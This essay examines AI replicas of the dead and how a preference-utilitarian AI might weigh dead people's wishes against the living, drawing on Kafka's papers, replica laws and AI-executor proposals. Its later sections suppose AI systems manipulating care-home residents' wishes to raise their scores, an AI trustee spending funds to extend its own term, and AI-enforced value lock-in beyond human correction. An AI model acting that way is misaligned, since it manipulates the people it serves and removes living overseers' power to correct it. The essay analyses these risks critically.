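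Even the best models exaggerated whatever now seems distinctive about the past. They put "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them, and made female characters too pious. A system that made the same mistake about wishes might decide that a Victorian widow wanted prayers at her grave because that fits the stereotype. Underwood and colleagues also point out that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. They tested models on social roles rather than named individuals, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could predict what a particular widow wanted.

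Training only on old texts creates other problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of models trained on Polish writing from before 1918 and reports how two of them continued a phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia. One produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The other gave invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. A historian may want a model to reproduce the prejudices of its sources, but a prejudice in the model's output is not evidence that any given person held it.

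In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a modern model. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. But Yakura and colleagues say that such conversations do not establish what people of the period believed, so a model can change someone's view of the dead without being right about them.

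### Whether a replica's words are evidence

A digital replica adds a dead person's face, voice or manner of speaking to a prediction. In May 2025, an Arizona court watched a video of an AI-generated likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. The likeness told the man who had killed Pelkey that it believed in forgiveness. Pelkey's sister had written the words. She said she was not ready to forgive the man herself, but thought her brother would have been.

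The video was some evidence of what Pelkey would have said, because his sister knew him well. It would have been equally good evidence if she had read the same words in her own voice. His face and voice made the statement more moving, but they gave the judge no further reason to think it was true.

If the replica composes its own words, their value as evidence depends on the records behind them. Suppose the publisher's chatbot tells the executor that Irene would be delighted with it. If that claim draws on a letter in which she hoped to keep talking to readers after her death, the executor should look at the letter. If the records contain nothing of the kind, the claim is a guess, and one that is easier to mistake for her testimony because it sounds like her. The publisher also chose how to train the chatbot and has an obvious interest in that answer.

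A replica is better evidence if the person checked it while alive. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. A will or instructions about a replica could be drafted the same way. The approved answers would be the person's own statements, although any answers the replica gave after their death would still be predictions.

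### Who may authorise a replica

Existing law is mostly concerned with whether whoever now controls a dead person's image has agreed to its use. A California law that took effect in 2025 restricts digital replicas of a dead person's voice or likeness in audiovisual works and sound recordings for 70 years after death. Making one requires permission from the rights holder, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. The law covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. Even if Irene had been famous, the law probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only produced text in her style.

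New York's 2021 law on replicas protects performers for 40 years after death if they lived in the state when they died. Originally, a producer could avoid liability by adding a clear disclaimer, but in December 2025 the state strengthened the requirement for consent from heirs or executors.

The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, though member states can make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their personal data. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, which might prevent deception but doesn't let the person depicted forbid them. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed going further by protecting everyone against realistic digital imitations made without consent, until 50 years after death.

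An heir's consent isn't the same as the dead person's. In 2024 the voice company ElevenLabs made agreements with the estates of Judy Garland and James Dean to use the actors' voices in its reading app. Dean died in 1955, so he very probably had no view about such a use. His estate's permission settles who gets paid and who can object, but it is little evidence of what he would have wanted.

People can refuse the use of their image after death, but they have to plan for it while alive. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his image to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. Under rules like California's, a person who wants to refuse has to do roughly the same and give the rights to someone who will go on refusing. A remark to a friend would not bind an heir who wanted to sell. Even Williams's arrangements did not stop people from making videos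 of him, and in October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending them to her.

OpenAI had released its video generator Sora 2 a week earlier. The company required consent for the likenesses of living people but allowed users to depict historical figures. Some users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his estate objected. OpenAI then stopped users from generating videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards. It said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used, and that an estate's representatives could ask it to block a likeness.

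This policy protects a dead person only if somebody asks. King has a well-organised estate, but most people don't. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that a user of Character.AI had made a chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered in 2006. The company removed it for breaking its rule against impersonation, but only after her family complained. It is not clear who would have noticed the chatbot if she had had no surviving relatives.

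## How should a preference-utilitarian AI settle conflicts between the dead and the living?

An AI system that helps to settle estates or allocate public money can't wait until philosophers agree about posthumous harm. When the dead and the living want different things, it needs some rule for comparing their wishes. A preference utilitarian who designs such a system has four main options:

- Exclusion: only living people's preferences count. Many living people want others to keep wills and last requests, and that wish counts like any other.
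- Parity: every preference counts according to its strength, whether or not its holder is alive.
- Discount: a dead person's preference counts for half as much as an equally strong preference of a living person.
- Credence: the system multiplies a dead person's preference by the probability that frustrating it matters at all, here 10 per cent.

Let $D$ be the strength of the dead person's wish, $L$ the strength of living people's wish to do something else, and $A$ the strength of living people's wish that others keep requests of this kind. The system should honour the request if

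$$wD + A > L,$$

where $w$ is 0 under exclusion, 1 under parity, 0.5 under the discount and 0.1 under the credence rule.

The discount and the credence enter the formula in the same way but mean different things. Under the discount, every dead person's wish is worth something, whereas the credence means there is a one in ten chance that these wishes all matter fully and otherwise none of them matters. If the system guesses wrong, it will be wrong about all the dead at once.

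### Four cases

The strengths in these cases are inventions for illustration, and the calculations come from none of the works cited.

- Burial: Ida asked for a grave beside her sister's, two hours' drive away ($D$ = 10). Her executor would rather use the local cemetery ($L$ = 2). Other people like to know that executors respect such requests ($A$ = 3).
- Endowment: in 1890 a donor left a fund to provide drinking troughs for working horses in a city that now has hardly any ($D$ = 20). Residents want the money to pay for a health clinic ($L$ = 60), while living donors want charities to keep to the terms of gifts ($A$ = 15). As a compromise, the fund could treat poor people's animals. This would satisfy the residents to the extent of 45, the living donors 10 and the dead donor 12.
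- Manuscripts: Kafka told Max Brod to burn his papers ($D$ = 100). Brod and a few others wanted them in print ($L$ = 40), and some writers want executors to obey such instructions ($A$ = 5).
- Ban: the former residents of an old town all wanted nobody to dance there on the holy day. The 10,000 present residents value their weekly dance on that day, each with strength 5 ($L$ = 50,000), though they also have some wish to respect their ancestors ($A$ = 2,000). The town has 13.2 dead residents for each living one, the same ratio as for the whole world, and each cared with strength 5 ($D$ = 660,000).

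| Case | Exclusion | Parity | Discount | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Honour, 3 to 2 | Honour, 13 to 2 | Honour, 8 to 2 | Honour, 4 to 2 |
| Endowment | Clinic, 60 to 55 | Animals, 67 to 60 | Animals, 61 to 60 | Clinic, 60 to 56.2 |
| Manuscripts | Publish, 40 to 5 | Burn, 105 to 40 | Burn, 55 to 40 | Publish, 40 to 15 |
| Ban | Allow dancing, 50,000 to 2,000 | Ban, 662,000 to 50,000 | Ban, 332,000 to 50,000 | Ban, 68,000 to 50,000 |

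All four rules favour the grave Ida wanted, but exclusion and the credence rule do so only because other people would hear what her executor did. If nobody ever would, as with the secret deathbed promise, then $A$ = 0 and these two rules favour the local cemetery, by 2 to 0 and 2 to 1 respectively.

The horse troughs score at most 35 and lose under every rule. The rules differ only on whether to stay close to the donor's purpose, and the answer changes when $w$ passes 5/12 (about 0.42). A system that compared only the troughs with the clinic would miss this difference, because it would choose the clinic under every rule. The options a system considers can therefore matter as much as the weight it gives the dead.

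The credence rule gives the oddest results. It overrides one man's wishes about his own papers but enforces what many dead strangers wanted other people not to do. Most people would probably want the reverse.

### Kafka's instruction to Brod

Franz Kafka had published little when he died in June 1924. Max Brod, his closest friend, found two undated notes in Kafka's desk, both addressed to Brod. In one, written in ink, Kafka asked him to burn all the remaining manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. In the other, written in pencil, he listed six works that could stand and asked Brod to burn everything else. Brod thought the pencilled note was the earlier one. He kept the papers and published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika*.

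Cohen (2015), in *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod*, thinks Kafka's notes created a moral obligation rather than a legal one. Kafka had studied law, but he gave the notes no date or title and never sent them. Even a valid will could not have legally required Brod to destroy the manuscripts Kafka had already given him. The family consented to what Brod did, and according to Literary Hub's *Kafka’s Last Wish, Brod’s First Betrayal*, Kafka's father signed a contract giving Brod the right to publish.

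Brod gave several reasons for disobeying. He had told Kafka that he would refuse such a request, so Kafka should have chosen another executor if he was serious. Kafka had written the notes in a period of severe self-criticism, and his last year was happier. Kafka had also resisted publication before and been fairly content with the results afterwards. Brod added that the value of the work would have been reason enough to disobey even if he had been sure what Kafka wanted.

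All but the last of these reasons are about Kafka's real wishes, and the evidence about those is mixed. He was correcting proofs of *A Hunger Artist* as he lay dying, which suggests that he wanted to leave something behind, but its title story was one of the six works he had spared, so this is weak evidence about the unfinished novels. His companion Dora Diamant burned some papers in front of him because he wanted her to. If Brod was right about the order of the notes, Kafka's instructions also became stricter. We have only Brod's account of the conversation in which he refused.

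The calculation can include the doubt about whether Kafka meant his instruction. Let $p$ be the probability that he did, and suppose that otherwise he wanted publication just as strongly. His expected wish for burning is then $100(2p - 1)$. Under parity, Brod should burn the papers if $100(2p-1) + 5 > 40$, which requires $p$ to be above 67.5 per cent. Under the discount, $p$ must be above 85 per cent. Someone who gives the dead full weight could therefore still defend Brod if they found his account of Kafka's state of mind fairly persuasive.

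Brod's final reason has nothing to do with Kafka's wishes. Suppose a million later readers each wanted to read the novels with strength 0.01. Their wishes total 10,000, and publication wins under all four rules. But readers want to read *The Trial* because Brod published it. If he had burned it, they would not have heard of it, so they would have had no wish to frustrate. If satisfying a preference only cancels a debit, their wishes add no reason to publish. For a preference utilitarian, the answer may depend less on the status of the dead than on whether it is good to create a wish and then satisfy it.

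The novelist Milan Kundera criticised Brod for publishing Kafka's diaries as well as his fiction, and for setting an example of disobeying dead friends. He admitted that he too would have published the three novels, but thought that anyone who did so should acknowledge breaking a moral law. Cohen finds this too harsh on Brod and wonders what the acknowledgement would achieve. Having to admit a wrong might make executors slower to commit another.

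Others have followed Brod's example. The Christian Science Monitor's *Franz Kafka* mentions Vladimir Nabokov, whose son published the unfinished novel Nabokov had wanted destroyed, and Ernest Hemingway, whose widow published some 600 letters against his instructions. Writers can learn from such cases that, as Cohen observes, the only sure way to have a wish carried out in full may be to do it themselves while they are alive. If an AI were known to overrule authors for the sake of readers, some authors might burn their work early. Readers would then lose books that a more obedient AI could at least have asked the authors to reconsider destroying.

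### Why a low credence may not protect the living

Someone who finds the case for posthumous harm weak might expect a credence of 10 per cent to settle most conflicts in favour of the living. It does when one dead person opposes several living ones. But with 13.2 dead people for each living one, the dead still count for 1.32 times as much as the living after the multiplication, provided they were united and cared equally strongly. The living prevail only if the credence is below about 7.6 per cent. (If the ratio is really 5 to 1, the threshold is 20 per cent.)

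One reply is that the dead were seldom united. If the former residents of the town had split 60 to 40 in favour of the ban, their net preference for it would be only 13,200 after the multiplication, and the dance would go ahead. The reply is usually correct, but it makes the freedom of the living depend on whether their ancestors happened to disagree.

A better reply is that 10 per cent is probably too high for this wish. The wish for a ban counts only if it matters when a dead person's wish is frustrated, and also when a wish about how *other people* live is frustrated. Someone who gives the first claim a probability of 10 per cent, and the second 30 per cent if the first is true, should multiply the weight of the dead's wishes by 0.03. That gives 19,800, well short of the total needed to justify the ban. If the dead were united in a wish about their own graves, that wish would keep the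 full 10 per cent and could still prevent archaeologists from opening them, but that result is much easier to accept.

A designer could also question the multiplication, which assumes that a unit of satisfaction is worth the same whether or not the dead count, so that including more people raises the stakes. The designer could instead give each moral view a fixed amount of influence, in proportion to its probability, however many people it includes. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates. Out of 100 delegates, 10 would represent the view that the dead count. They couldn't ban dancing, but they could trade their votes on other matters for things like Ida's grave, which matter little to the other delegates.

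The objection to fixed influence is that the stakes would be higher if the dead mattered. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a building contains a hundred people, a demolition crew should consider the number of people as well as the probability. Philosophers disagree about whether moral uncertainty works like uncertainty about who is in a building. If it does, a very large number of dead people can outweigh almost any doubt about whether they matter.

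Finally, a designer could forbid the system from restricting living people's choices about their own lives solely for the sake of the dead. This rule would reliably protect the dancers, but the designer should admit that it limits preference utilitarianism rather than applying it.

### Inflated wishes

Any rule that gives weight to the wishes of the dead also gives the living a reason to exaggerate. A woman who says she wants a quiet street during her lifetime will have to live on it, and may have to give up something else to get it. Neither consequence discourages her from exaggerating what she wants for the street after her death. If an AI took her word for it, she could outweigh 1,000 neighbours who each care with strength 5 by declaring a strength of 5,001, or by leaving thousands of separate instructions that all express the same wish.

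The law of wills largely avoids this problem because people can give away only what they own. Kafka also asked Brod to collect and burn letters that belonged to other people, and Cohen notes that this request could never have bound the letters' owners. A preference-utilitarian sum has no such limit, so the AI's designer has to add one.

The AI could give everyone 100 points to divide among their wishes about the time after their death. A person who leaves a thousand instructions can then give each only a tenth of a point on average. But someone who cares desperately about her grave gets no more points than someone who hardly cares what happens, and preference utilitarians want to measure that difference.

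The system could instead look at what people gave up for a wish while they were alive. Feinberg's founder gave thirty years to his institution, which is far better evidence of how much he cared about it than any declaration. For money, the system would have to measure the sacrifice as a share of the person's wealth, since a rich man can spend $10,000 more easily than a poor woman can spend $100. This method is unfair to people who died suddenly at twenty, before they had given up anything for what they wanted. It also doesn't limit the influence of sincere fanatics. A movement could teach its members to care about little except what happens in five hundred years, and under parity it would gain influence if it succeeded.

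### Induced wishes

A system that maximises satisfied preferences may also find it easier to change what people want than to give it to them. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that changing a preference is sometimes the right way to satisfy people. If a teenager with a terrible voice wants to be a pop star, her parents may be right to interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want different ones, a friend might try to change one partner's mind.

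Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes people's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they passionately want it to be even. The machine maximises satisfaction, but few people would want to use it. It isn't enough for them to object that they want their preferences left alone, because the machine could remove that wish first. Zinke suggests a rule of satisfying the preferences people already have and changing them only when that is impossible. But the reason for such a rule seems to be respect for autonomy, and Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians can justify it on their own terms.

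Zinke doesn't discuss the dead, but such a maximiser could easily exploit wishes about the time after death. An AI companion in a chain of care homes could persuade 1,000 residents to want the standard funeral they are going to get anyway. If each new wish has a strength of 10, the system adds 10,000 to its total of satisfied preferences without changing a single funeral. Once the residents die, they can't change their minds. If a person's last wish is the one that counts, whoever talks to them last has the most influence, and that may well be the system.

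Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a version of the theory that might seem to solve this. It places value in the things people want rather than in the fact that people get them, so making more people want standard funerals should not make those funerals more valuable. But preferences are still supposed to be the source of the value, and he does not see how the version's defenders could show that what is valuable stays the same when people's preferences change.

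The suggested rule has its own awkward implication. Zinke's rule allows the system to change preferences when they can't all be satisfied, as is the case with the town's residents and their ancestors. A system that followed it would try to talk the living out of dancing, because the dead can't change their preferences.

A designer could reduce the incentive by fixing the wishes that count towards the system's score before the system starts to advise anyone. The score should still allow for changes that follow from good advice. A woman who wants a grave in a full churchyard may prefer a nearby woodland cemetery once she hears about it, and her new wish should count. Someone independent of the system could ask her what she wants and record her answer. The system could then help her think about her funeral without gaining anything from what she decides.

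### An executor that does not die

Max Brod could override Kafka's instruction to burn his papers because Kafka needed another person to carry it out. An AI executor might have burned them right away. Human executors die, lose interest and reinterpret what the dead wanted, but an AI need not do any of these things.

People have begun to plan for AIs that carry out the wishes of the dead. *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses whether someone who sets up a trust could train an AI to carry out their wishes forever, perhaps as trustee. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) presents a speculative design for agents that act indefinitely for people who have died. On a public website, visitors talk to an AI interviewer, draft and revise their instructions, and watch a rehearsal of what the agent would do after their death.

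Such an executor would become more powerful as its funds grew. Lam points out that trusts keep earning returns on behalf of their dead founders. As an illustration, a $10 million fund that grew by 2 per cent a year after inflation and spending would be worth about $525 million after 200 years. The founder's wishes would then have about fifty times as much money behind them, although nobody alive would have met the founder.

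Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that AI could enforce instructions over very long periods. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their examples include reverence for a particular religion and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

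The argument has three parts:

1. Digital systems can preserve a detailed set of values without loss. Error correction repairs small faults, and copies in many places survive local disasters. The stored values could take the form of a whole mind, which could answer questions that its creators never considered.
2. An institution could keep its AI systems faithful to those values. When a new kind of problem arose, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, describe the problem to each in a different way and compare their answers.
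3. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could prevent anyone else from stopping it.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of the second part than of the others, because an AI that keeps learning might gradually change its values. They also claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that people are likely to build them.

The third part fails for an ordinary executor. An AI trustee that manages a fund for horse troughs can't use force to carry out the will. It depends on courts, banks and legislatures, and living people can change the law. Faithfully executing a will becomes lock-in only if the living also lose the power to overrule the will. That could happen if AI systems also enforce the law and nobody can change their instructions.

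Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that death limits how long values persist, because each generation is replaced by one that doesn't fully share its views. AGI could remove this limit. A government could consult an unchanged copy of the AGI that first learned its constitution, instead of asking a supreme court to interpret the old text. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of the founders.

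MacAskill also argues that people can achieve permanent control in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. The same could be true of an executor on a smaller scale. A trustee with a fixed thirty-year term, a large fund and an instruction to preserve the founder's purpose has a reason to spend some of the money on getting its term extended.

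The economist Robin Hanson had raised doubts about this kind of argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that being immortal doesn't give something stable values. Cities, clubs and firms can outlast everyone in them, yet what they value often changes, and old software stops working properly. The fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues propose are a partial answer, since a club can't restart its founding members. If Hanson is right anyway, an executor might after two centuries be pursuing something that neither the founder nor the living ever wanted.

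*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States might bind its own future use of AI, notes that it is already hard to steer one system reliably and would presumably be harder to control how its successors behave. An executor that lasts for centuries will need many successors. Many people also consider the ability to alter a system necessary for preventing accidents, and anyone who could make good principles permanent could do the same with bad ones.

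### Expiry and revision

The case for limiting an AI executor's instructions starts from the limits of human executors. When an executor died or lost patience, or a court found a convenient reading of an old will, the living regained some control without anyone deciding how long a wish should last. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes mourning, inheritance and ancestor veneration as ways that cultures end the agency of the dead. An AI executor that never tires would remove several of these limits at once, so the living would need to replace them deliberately.

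Instructions also become unsuitable as the world changes, and the dead can't correct them. Suppose an instruction has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently unsuitable, and that it does 1 unit of good each year while suitable and 3 units of harm each year after that. Without any review, continuing to follow it does more expected harm than good once the chance that it is still suitable falls below 75 per cent, which happens after about 14 years.

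Automatic expiry after 14 years is flawed because, by the same calculation, about three quarters of the instructions it ended would still have been doing good. A review that could identify the harmful instructions would stop those and let the rest continue.

Defenders of permanent instructions can reply that reviewers have interests of their own. Brod wanted to publish, and the English crown took money left for teaching Jewish law and gave it to a Christian cause. Relatives and charities are often short of money when they claim to know what the dead would really have wanted. A faithful AI executor would protect people who left no powerful friends and treat a poor woman's instructions as seriously as a famous man's. Some wishes also lose most of their value if they lapse early. Someone who pays to keep a forest undisturbed for five hundred years gets little of what she wanted if loggers arrive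 after fifty.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability might be good, since people may want to make certain basic rights permanent. An institution could, on their proposal, resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This also seems a sensible model for an executor, which could refuse a bribe or a relative's self-serving reinterpretation of the dead person's wishes and still accept a decision by a court or legislature. The executor could argue for those wishes at a review, but it shouldn't conduct the review or spend the fund on influencing the result.

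Any such arrangement needs living people who are entitled to complain. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trusts were traditionally required to have identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. The law now allows some trusts without such beneficiaries, for example for the care of pets or frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely allows them for maintaining AI companions in perpetuity. If an AI is the trustee of a trust that serves only a dead founder's purpose, there may be nobody left to notice that something has gone wrong.

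An AI should also be slower to carry out instructions that nobody can reverse, because review may come too late. If a court tells an executor to stop funding horse troughs after a century, the city has lost only the money already spent. If Kafka's executor had been a machine that obeyed his notes at once, no later review could have recovered *The Trial*. The machine could instead have sealed the papers, unread, for some years while a court considered the notes. This would have frustrated part of Kafka's wish, since he asked Brod to burn everything as soon as possible, but it would have respected his privacy in the meantime and left the court free to have the papers burned or kept.
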